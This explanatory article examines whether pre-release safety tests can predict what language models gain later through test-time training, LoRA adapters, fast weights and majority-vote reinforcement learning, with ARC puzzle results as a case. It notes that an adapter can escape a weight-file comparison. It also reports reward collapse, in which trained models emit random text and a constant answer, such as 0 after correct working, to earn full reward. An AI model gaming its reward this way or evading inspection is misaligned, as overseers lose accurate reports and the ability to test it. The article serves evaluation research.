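# Test-time training and self-generated curricula: can tests before release anticipate what a model learns afterwards?

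## How a released model's weights can change, and what a pre-release test measures

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training sets. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has about 175 billion of them. Developers usually train a model, test it, release it, and then leave its weights unchanged until the next version. Test-time training instead keeps updating the weights while the model works on a problem, using data drawn from that problem. Related methods train a model on its own earlier answers (a self-training loop) or on tasks it produces itself (a self-generated curriculum).

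These methods matter for safety because developers rely heavily on pre-release tests. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) say that developers usually measure a model's dangerous capabilities and then choose safeguards to match. They point out that this works only to the extent that developers can elicit, before release, the capabilities that other people will elicit afterwards.

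### How training changes weights

A model with a single weight, w, multiplies its input by w. If w is 2, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the model outputs 4, which is too low. Training expresses the mistake as a loss, here half the squared error, which is 2. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w varies, here −4, so the loss falls as w rises. A gradient step moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 2 to 2.4, the output from 4 to 4.8, and the loss from 2 to 0.72. A language model's loss is high when the model gave low probability to the text that came next. One step can adjust billions of its weights together.

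Fine-tuning continues training from a model that already works. A company might take a general model and train it on a few thousand English questions, each paired with the database query that answers it. Full fine-tuning produces a second complete set of weights, which takes a lot of storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains and stores far fewer numbers. It freezes each large table of weights, W, and trains an adapter made of two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model runs on W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they hold 8,000. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

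For GPT-3, storing only the adapter cut the file for a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues got results about as good as full fine-tuning, or better, on most of the language tasks they tried. An operator can add, remove or swap an adapter in moments. A changed model can therefore consist of a small file next to an untouched large one, and an inspector who compared only the large file with the tested version would find no difference.

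Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each answer, whereas fine-tuning on examples requires someone to supply good answers. A verifier is anything that computes the score automatically. Suppose a model writes eight versions of a function that sorts a list, a program runs each version against a set of tests, and three pass. A gradient step then makes the model more likely to write those three and less likely to write the other five, and the process repeats with eight new attempts. The score can also vary by degree. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, reward code for graphics chips by the inverse of its running time, and give zero to code that fails a validity check. The loop can run unattended, without anyone knowing the best answer beforehand. Its weak point is the verifier, because training favours whatever scores well, whether or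 not the score reflects what people wanted.

### Three ways a released system improves

A released system can improve without any change to its weights. One way is a better harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for finding algorithms, stores past attempts at a problem and builds new prompts from them, while the model stays frozen. In *EvoTest* (2025), a second agent reads the full transcript after each attempt at a task and rewrites the first agent's whole configuration, again without updating the model's weights. Such a system learns from experience in the ordinary sense, but what it learns is stored in its prompts and settings.

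Another way is to use more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. The gains can be large. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique for combining a model's sampled answers that let Qwen3-4B, a small open model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

The remaining way is to change the weights, and it is the only one considered here. A tester who had thought of a better harness or a bigger computing budget could have tried it on the same weights before release. To test the effect of changed weights, the tester would also have had to do the training, possibly on data that did not exist yet. Goemans and colleagues divide improvements differently. They group narrow fine-tuning with tools and harnesses as "systems gain", and treat continual learning, in which a model acquires knowledge throughout its working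 life, as a separate and mostly future matter. That grouping suits a paper about which improvements escape the original developer, but it is less useful for judging how far a test result still applies.

In practice the three are often mixed, which makes reported gains hard to interpret. The system from Yuksekgonul and colleagues stores past attempts, as AlphaEvolve does, but it also trains on the 512 answers it samples at each of 50 steps. Some of any improvement would have come from the number of attempts alone, so they gave the frozen model the same number, 25,600, and compared the results. Without a control like this, a result for test-time training provides little evidence of what the training did.

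### From local learning to image classifiers

The idea of training a model after seeing the question dates from the 1970s, when statisticians began to fit a new straight line for each query, giving most weight to the data points near it. Together, these lines can follow a curve that a single line cannot. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains more generally that a model that never changes has to handle every input it might receive, although only one of them will come next.

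Bottou and Vapnik (1992), in *Local Learning Algorithms*, applied the approach to neural networks. They first trained a network on images of handwritten digits. For each new image, they then found the most similar training images and retrained only the network's last layer, using just those images, because retraining the whole network each time would have taken too long. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that the algorithm had an error rate of 3.3%, lower than any earlier system on that benchmark, but was "quite slow". Three months later, a colleague achieved a lower error rate with a different method.

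Vladimir Vapnik also stated a principle behind such work, transduction, which is that a learner should look for "the answer that you really need but not a more general one". Joachims (1999), in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*, applied it to sorting documents by topic. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Joachims's version measured the gap over the unlabelled test documents as well as the labelled training ones. Joachims's later chapter in *Semi-Supervised Learning* explains why this helps. Given one labelled document about physics, another about cooking and four unlabelled ones, a learner can sort the four using which words tend to appear together, even when a document shares no informative word with the labelled example of its class. On a collection of Reuters news stories,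 the advantage shrank as the number of labelled examples grew.

Test-time training got its present name from work on image classifiers. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted a classifier to cope with pictures unlike its training data, such as noisy or blurred ones. At test time they had only one unlabeled picture, so they made up a task whose labels they could generate themselves. They rotated the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the rotation. Ten small gradient steps on this task adjusted the early layers, which it shared with the main task, and the network then classified the picture.

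The gains were uneven. On a new set of 2,000 photographs built to resemble an older benchmark, the error fell from 16.7% to 15.9%. On video frames, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs but did not change for airplanes. Most of the airplane frames that Sun and colleagues inspected had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation, so the model had nothing to learn from predicting it. They also proved, for a simple class of models, that one small gradient step on the made-up task lowers the loss on the real task whenever the two tasks' gradients point in sufficiently similar directions. Across 75 test sets, the correlation between gradient agreement and improvement was 0.93. The made-up task needs no human labels, but training on it helps only to the extent that getting better at it also improves performance on the real task, and the same limit applies to every later method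 in which a model supplies its own training signal.

### Which updates last, and who starts them

Sun and colleagues ran their method in two versions, and the difference between them is probably the most important one for a tester. The standard version discarded the updated weights after each picture, so it started every picture from the same checkpoint, the weights from which the later training begins. The online version took one gradient step per picture and carried the updated weights forward, so by the last picture in a run of 50,000 the network had already gone through 49,999 updates. On several kinds of corrupted image, the online version's accuracy was still climbing towards the end of the run.

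Most early work on language models followed the standard version. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) retrieved up to 50 similar passages for each test text and took about one gradient step on each passage. They then measured how well the model predicted the text and reset the weights. On average, their measure of prediction error fell by 20%. They considered letting the changes accumulate, but thought this would make sense only if each text resembled the one before. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) defined test-time training as temporary. By default, they trained a separate LoRA adapter for each task, such as a single visual puzzle.

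Surveys of the field sort methods a little differently, by when the learning happens. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) separates adaptation within a single task from learning that carries over to later ones. The two divisions mostly coincide, though an operator could keep an adapter from one task and load it for the next. A discarded update can still be harmful. If a model could find something dangerous, such as a way into a particular computer network, it needs to find it only once, and resetting the weights afterwards does not undo the discovery. The reset does prevent learning from accumulating, because the model starts the next problem from the checkpoint that the developer tested.

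Updates also differ in who decides that they should happen. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the defining feature of the systems it reviews. In conventional training, engineers choose the data and schedule the updates, whereas the survey's self-evolving agents start their own exploration and modify themselves based on what they find. The survey describes full autonomy as an aspiration, not the current norm, and many systems fall in between. Sun and colleagues' online classifier updated itself without anyone approving each step, but people had written the procedure and fixed the step size. When people run an update, they have a natural opportunity to retest the model, but an automatic process has none unless somebody builds it in.

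### What the test measures

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test as having tasks with success criteria, repeated attempts at each task, and a grader that scores the attempts. When the test is of an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, the score measures the model and its harness together. A pre-release test therefore measures one checkpoint in one harness, with a given amount of testing effort.

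A model's test score depends a good deal on how much effort testers put in. A common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, but with the same weights and 50 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 92%. Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or some fine-tuning. They could always do more of it, so a low score is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a high one. A low score can also come from a flawed test. Anthropic reports that one of its models, Opus 4.5, "failed" a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, a broken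 task is a more likely explanation than an incapable model. Goemans and colleagues think the upper limit of a model's abilities is becoming too hard to measure, and note that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time.

All of this applies to a model whose weights stay fixed. Suppose instead that a developer tests a checkpoint, finds that it fails nearly all of a set of dangerous tasks, and releases it, and that an automated process then trains the model for a month on problems it has set itself. The test result strictly describes only the old weights, but the new ones were made from them by gradient steps on data that the model helped to produce. If such training can only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, a careful test with many attempts might have detected most of the abilities it showed later.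 If the training can add abilities that no amount of sampling from the original model would have revealed, the same test could be badly misleading, and the developer would have had no sign of this on the day of release.

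## Test-time training on puzzles and long documents

Much of the evidence on test-time training in language models comes from one collection of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets another input grid and two attempts to draw the matching output, with no credit for a grid that is nearly right. In an easy puzzle, each input might show a blue shape above a grey floor, and each output the same shape resting on the floor.

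The ARC puzzles require little knowledge beyond the idea of an object and some simple counting and geometry. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%, while GPT-3 scored 0% on a public set. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so a developer cannot prepare a model for any particular one in advance. This makes ARC a useful small-scale case for studying what a pre-release test can anticipate. A model may fail nearly all the puzzles when first tested, then solve many of them after training on the data that comes with each puzzle.

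### Turning three examples into a training set

Akyürek and colleagues worked with Meta's Llama models, whose released versions do poorly on ARC. They first fine-tuned the models on synthetic puzzles, separate from the test puzzles. They then ran test-time training from that checkpoint, separately for each puzzle.

Akyürek's team used each puzzle's demonstration pairs to build smaller puzzles of the same form, and trained the model on those instead of training it to produce each output grid from its input grid alone. For a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, they showed the model A and B in full, followed by the input of C, and trained it to produce the output of C. Leaving out each pair in turn gives three such puzzles, and swapping the order of the two visible pairs brings the total to six.

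Next, the team made more items by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, applying the same change to every grid in an item. Rotating all the grids in the falling-shape puzzle by 90 degrees makes the shapes slide sideways to a wall instead of dropping to a floor. This changes the rule slightly, but the item is still a valid puzzle with a known answer. A grid has eight orientations, counting mirror images, which would turn the six items into 48. Using the original colours and four reshuffled versions would make 240. Ten colours can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, so far more items were possible, but the team set a limit of 250 per puzzle to save computing time. All the items derive from three examples that a person made.

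A few gradient steps on these items train the puzzle's own LoRA adapter. The loss covers errors on the hidden output and on the outputs of all visible pairs except the first, since nobody could infer the rule before seeing an example.

The adapted model answers the real question by solving several transformed copies of it. A program reverses the transformation on each answer, so that all the answers refer to the original grid, and then takes a two-round vote. It first keeps the three most frequent answers from each kind of transformation, such as all the copies turned by 90 degrees. It then picks the two most frequent answers across all the transformations as the two permitted attempts. A mistake that the model makes only when the grid is turned sideways will usually be outvoted. This voting did nearly as well as always choosing the right answer whenever any copy produced it.

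### How much the training added

Akyürek and colleagues compared versions of the method on 80 puzzles, using a model with one billion weights. They reported that the full method raised accuracy from 5% to 29%. Without the flips, rotations and recolourings, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles. It solved 11 fewer when trained on single pairs instead of small puzzles, and 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter.

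The reported figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper gives those losses as 55%, 38% and 24%, which is correct only if the full method solved 29 of 80 puzzles (36%). Elsewhere it gives the gain as 27.5 percentage points. The improvement is large whichever figure is correct.

Every version in this comparison started from the same checkpoint and had the same handful of examples per puzzle. But a tester who estimated the effect of test-time training using only the simpler recipe, which trains on single pairs, would have missed more than a third of the puzzles that the full method solved. The score before test-time training was not a reliable guide either. A model with three billion weights did better than the one-billion model before the training, but the two scored the same after it.

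For their main results, the team used models with eight billion weights and all 400 puzzles in ARC's public evaluation set. They also borrowed parts of BARC, another group's system, which combines a model that predicts grids with one that writes programs to carry out a puzzle's rule, an approach called program synthesis.

| Starting model | What happened at test time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues' fine-tuned model | No test-time training | 18.3% |
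| Akyürek and colleagues' fine-tuned model | Their training and voting | 47.1% |
| BARC's grid-predicting model | BARC's own test-time training | 39.3% |
| BARC's grid-predicting model | Akyürek and colleagues' training and voting | 53.0% |
| BARC's grid-predicting model | The same, plus BARC's program synthesis | 61.9% |

The last score, which the paper's text gives as 61.9% and its results table and the competition's leaderboard give as 62.8%, is about the same as the average person's, 60.2%. The best person scored 97.8%. The rise from 18.3% to 47.1% overstates the effect of changing the weights, because it also includes the effect of voting, which works on a frozen model too. The two BARC rows without program synthesis are perhaps more informative for a tester. Both start from the same model and use test-time training, but a better recipe for the training and voting added almost 14 percentage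 points. A developer who had run BARC's recipe before release would have got an estimate that looked sensible but was much too low.

The scores on public puzzles may also be somewhat inflated. The puzzles had been online for years, so Llama's original training data may have included some of them, and the team tuned its settings on 80 of them. The combined system scored 47.5% on a separate set of 100 hidden puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles may differ more from the training puzzles.

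The same team also found gains outside ARC, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly text-based reasoning tasks such as putting adjectives in the right order or closing a sequence of brackets. They used an eight-billion-weight Llama model without the preliminary fine-tuning. Each task came with ten solved examples, which they shuffled into 40 different orders to make training items, because text cannot be rotated or recoloured as ARC puzzles can. The model scored 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with the ten examples in its prompt, and 57.8% with test-time training on those examples as well. This comparison is better controlled than the one on ARC, because the model sees the same ten examples in the last two conditions and neither uses voting.

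Test-time training raised scores by at least 2 percentage points on 12 of the 27 tasks, and by 20 to 50 points on a few, including the bracket task. Scores fell by at least 2 points on two tasks. On one of these, working out whether a logical expression is true, the score fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek's team suspect that the training helps with tasks that have a regular structure the model can pick up from examples, and does little for tasks that need step-by-step calculation, but they say the reason is still an open question. Sharing one adapter across all the tasks improved the results here, although it had hurt them on ARC. Practice on ordering five objects also helped with ordering three. If that holds more widely, training on one harmless task could unintentionally raise a model's score on a related one.

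The method depends on correct worked examples. In both benchmarks a person supplied the answers, and the model only learned to use them better. The method would not help with a task for which nobody has a solved example, as is the case in many of the situations that worry safety researchers.

### The ARC competitions from 2024 to 2026

The ARC Prize competitions offer a broader comparison, because hundreds of teams tried to solve the same hidden puzzles with any method they liked. In 2024, entries had to solve 100 private puzzles in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. Both scores belong to MindsAI, a team that had started using test-time training on ARC in 2023. MindsAI chose not to publish its 2024 method, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who also used test-time training and scored 53.5%.

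Chollet and colleagues found no entry that scored above 11% by having a model with frozen weights draw the output grid directly. That gap is strong evidence that test-time training was essential to this kind of system. Other approaches also scored well without it. An entry that searched by brute force through programs in a small purpose-built language reached 40%, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt got 43% on a different hidden set, with far more computing power, by having the frozen model GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle.

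It is less clear what the training does inside the model. In the 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues describe it as recombining functions that the weights already contain, so that a few gradient steps assemble them into a solver for the puzzle. If they are right, the starting checkpoint limits what the training can produce, and a sufficiently thorough test might find those functions beforehand. CompressARC, a system described in their next report, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), fits this account poorly. It is a network with only 76,000 weights that starts from random values and trains on one puzzle at a time for about 20 minutes, and it solves 20% of the puzzles in the original benchmark's evaluation set. The training has no earlier knowledge to recombine, so any ability must come from the network's design and the puzzle's own examples. CompressARC is a research curiosity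 that can only do these puzzles, but it shows that a model whose starting weights would score zero on a test can still gain real ability through training.

The 2025 competition used ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, and scores dropped sharply. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with 24.03% at about 20 cents per puzzle. It built on the ARChitects' test-time training and added a lot of synthetic training data. MindsAI also used test-time training and came third with 12.64%. Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top scores of both years.

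A year later, the benchmark was close to solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize, according to results the ARC Prize Foundation released on December 4, 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25%.

The published evidence does not establish that this was another success for test-time training. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but does not say which of the four teams trained weights on the test puzzles. The field uses "adaptation" loosely. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the harder puzzles, applies the term to all the top teams of 2024, including the brute-force program search that took third place.

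At least one very strong entry relied mainly on methods other than test-time training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to run several coding agents, each of which writes and tests programs for a puzzle in its own workspace. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. One of the selected entries did use weights trained by reinforcement learning, but that training took place before the run, and the entry loaded the weights at start-up. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, not to any single component. It therefore seems unsafe to credit test-time training with any particular share of the rise from 24% to 91%, especially as the open models available to teams had also improved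 in the meantime.

### Large gains with the weights fixed

Results on the newest ARC benchmark show how much a score can change without any change to the model's weights. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Using fewer actions, relative to people who tried the same games, earns a higher score.

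According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, which the Foundation calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the medium setting, it scored 38.6% and 98.4%. The adapter also cost less to run, because the model needed less work to finish each game.

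OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had settled an open problem in mathematics, so OpenAI's researchers were surprised that it could hardly play simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

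In one sense these models learned during the test. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 went further by storing confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, though their weights did not change on the test games. An observer who saw only the scores could not tell this kind of learning from gradient steps.

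The difference matters a great deal for a pre-release test, though, because more careful elicitation could have revealed the higher scores without any training. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, but the same weights could already produce the higher score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was already using the two settings in its own products.

The harness effect also weakens any comparison across years or teams. Changing the harness shifted GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at a single reasoning setting, more than the 29 points that Akyürek and colleagues gained on the full public set from training and voting together.

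### Weights that change as the model reads

Fine-tuning a separate adapter for every question is awkward in a commercial product, and in 2024 Chollet and colleagues expected companies to need a couple of years to adopt the technique. Other research builds the updating into the model itself, usually to handle long documents.

A standard language model uses attention to read a long text. Before it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), it compares the current position with every earlier one. It has to keep a record of each earlier token, and every prediction takes more work as the text grows. A model with fast weights instead stores what it has read in a fixed-size set of weights that it changes while reading. Its other weights, called slow weights, stay as the developer trained them. Akyürek and colleagues note that researchers also use the term "test-time training" for this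 approach, in which the update resembles fitting a small regression so that the model can recall earlier material.

A toy version shows the appeal and the drawback. Suppose a text says Anna has locker 7 and Ben has locker 2. The model represents Anna as (1, 0) and Ben as (0.6, 0.8), and it has two fast weights that start at zero. To recall a locker, it multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the results. After the sentence about Anna, one gradient step of size 1 on half the squared error changes the weights to (7, 0), and a query for Anna gives 7. For Ben, those weights give 4.2, which is 2.2 too high, so the next step changes them to (5.68, −1.76). A query for Ben now gives 2, but a query for Anna gives 5.68, because the codes for the two names overlap. More fast weights would leave more room to keep the names apart, but a long enough text will fill any fixed number of them,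 and the model will start to recall details less accurately.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* presents a full-scale design, TTT-E2E, which uses ordinary next-token prediction as its training task. The model attends only to roughly the last 8,000 tokens. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step to reduce its prediction error on that batch, updating some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. By the end of a long report, the model can no longer attend to the first pages, but training on them has changed its weights.

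Gradient steps like these could easily damage an unprepared model, so the researchers trained the starting weights with the updating switched on. They let the model take its steps on a text, measured how well it predicted along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to improve that result. This is a form of meta-learning, or training a model so that it will learn well later. It makes the initial training slower and more complicated, since each adjustment must account for all the small steps that follow from it.

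In tests on models with three billion weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E kept benefiting from extra text about as well as a model with full attention, unlike Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two well-known designs with fixed-size memories. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E also ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But it was much worse at finding one specific detail in a long text, as the locker example suggests.

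*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) applies the approach to existing models. It uses one of the tables of weights already in a standard model's layers as the fast weights, rather than adding a separate memory. The model updates this table after each chunk of text, using a training task designed to help it predict what comes next. A developer can add this ability to a finished model with some further training. The method improved a four-billion-weight model on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens of text, and it did better than competing fast-weight designs in models trained from scratch.

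Both these designs and the puzzle method change the weights, but these designs should be much easier to test before release because the tester does not have to guess which training recipe somebody will apply later. The step size, the layers that change and the training task are all part of the model. Giving the model a long text also runs its updates, and the same text will produce the same weights, apart from small rounding differences.

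The tester still has to choose the texts. A tester who used only short questions would learn nothing about the updates, because TTT-E2E takes no gradient step until it has read about 1,000 tokens. The content probably matters too, since a technical manual on a dangerous subject could change the model's relevant abilities more than a novel of the same length would. The published results for TTT-E2E stop at 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. An agent that worked for weeks without a reset would read far more than that, and its weights could end up very different from any the tester had tried.

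## Reinforcement learning on the test problem itself

Unlike the ARC methods, reinforcement learning needs no worked examples, so in principle a model can train on a problem that nobody has solved. But it does need a score that reflects real success, which is hard to find. Some systems score the model's answers by treating the most common one as correct. Others get the score from outside the model, for example from a proof checker or a timer, and these external scores have proved much more dependable.

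### Treating the most common answer as correct

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on benchmark questions without showing them the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common final answer becomes the majority-vote label. An answer scores 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. A gradient step on 32 of the answers then makes the matching ones more likely. The model later answers the same questions with its new weights, so the labels can change during training.

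Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model writes 16 answers instead of 64. In a good case, seven of them are 12, and 10, 15 and 20 each come up three times. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, so every answer gets the same score it would have got from an answer key. The simplest form of training subtracts the question's average score, here about 0.44, from each score, so each 12 counts as +0.56 and each other answer as −0.44.

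In a bad case, five of the 16 answers are 15, three are 12, which is correct, and four other wrong answers come up twice each. The label is now 15. The five answers of 15 score 1 and the three correct ones score 0, so the update makes the model more likely to answer 15 and less likely to answer 12. The other eight answers still correctly score 0, because they are wrong and do not match the label.

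Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "lucky hit" and think it helps explain why their method works on hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion weights, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. At first, 92% of the individual scores were correct even though only 37% of the labels were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

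The scores' 92% accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because most scores can be right even when training encourages a wrong answer. If three of 16 answers agree on something wrong and the other 13 are all different wrong answers, 13 of the 16 scores are right, but training encourages only the wrong answer that the three share. With an answer key, all 16 would have scored 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

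The method does work, at least on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy with a single answer rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. Training with the true answers did only slightly better on MATH-500. Training on one mathematics benchmark also raised scores on the others. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and one of the Mistral models fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

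Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower share than on the next three levels of difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and Zuo and colleagues limited answers to 3,072, so many may have been cut off. After training, its answers averaged 624 tokens and it solved 71.2% of these problems.

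### How a model learns to agree with itself

A majority-vote reward is flawed because a model that gives the same answer to every question receives the maximum reward, since its answers always match the majority.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that long training leads to almost exactly this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, once with majority-vote labels and once with the true answers. Both versions first improved at about the same rate on separate test questions. After about 400 to 600 steps, the majority-vote version peaked at about 75% of the other's final performance. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward suddenly rose. The researchers read its output and found essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question.

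A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two answers from a model that had trained on science questions for 846 steps. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward. A tester who graded only final answers would have concluded that the model could solve neither problem.

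Zuo and colleagues had suggested that their method could enable "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets", but a year later an overlapping team concluded that it could not (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). They first analysed training on a single question, where each round raises the odds of the most common answer. If every round doubled those odds, an answer that started at 40% would rise to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, and eventually close to 100%. All the other answers would shrink towards zero, including the correct one if it had started in second place.

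He and colleagues then tested five rewards that a model can compute from its own output, including majority voting and several measures of the model's confidence. All five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. Some of the confidence rewards failed by making the answers very short or very repetitive. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

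In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. This would explain why training on AIME's 30 problems was stable. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse on AIME. They suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each question, after which every attempt gets the same score and the model has nothing left to learn. With thousands of questions, new disagreements between attempts keep arising, and the model can easily remove them all by giving the same answer to every question.

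### Why wrong labels can still help

The analysis of a single question does not explain two results. If training only strengthens the answer that was already most common, a trained model should do no better than a vote among the original model's answers, but Zuo and colleagues found that it did much better. In a study by He and colleagues, a model was trained on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the training labels were correct, but the model had still improved on other benchmarks.

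Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer the best explanation so far in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update adds up the gradients from many questions and applies the total to the model's shared weights. In their measurements, with 64 to 128 questions per update, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong label has little effect on its own question. Gradients from correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, while those from wrong labels push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out.

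They tested this by deliberately corrupting the scores, and found that whether the errors had something in common mattered much more than how many there were. When they reversed about 20% of the scores at random, the expected update still pointed the same way as the one from the true answers. When they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the cosine between the two updates (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell to 0.29. With about 31% reversed this way, the cosine was slightly negative, so training would have made the model worse.

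Training on some problems can also correct a model's answers to others. Wilson and colleagues found 66 problems among the hardest in MATH-500 where the original model's most common answer was wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the most common answer was right for 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

This account covers only the early part of training. Wilson and colleagues trained a single model for 20 steps. Even in that short run, training on the true answers raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority-vote labels raised it only to 77.2%. The account is also compatible with the later collapse, because once a model starts answering 0 to many different questions, its errors share a pattern and would no longer cancel.

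### Ways to prevent or postpone the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on all their test sets, so a small set of questions with known answers is enough to show when to stop. Setting aside 1% of the DAPO problems for this purpose worked well. The collapse therefore limits training that runs entirely unattended, but an operator who saves copies of the model during training can keep the best one.

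The same team also took all the labels from the starting checkpoint, so that a drifting model could not change them. This kept training stable and did about as well as the original method. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that such labels captured far less of the useful update. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse.

Other researchers have tried to improve the labels. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses reworded versions of each question, and its voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models for which accuracy fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer does not gain votes in every round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that taking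 more samples corrects a vote that went wrong by chance, but not one where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

He and colleagues think that taking the reward from outside the model is more promising. A proof checker, for example, stays equally reliable however long the model trains.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

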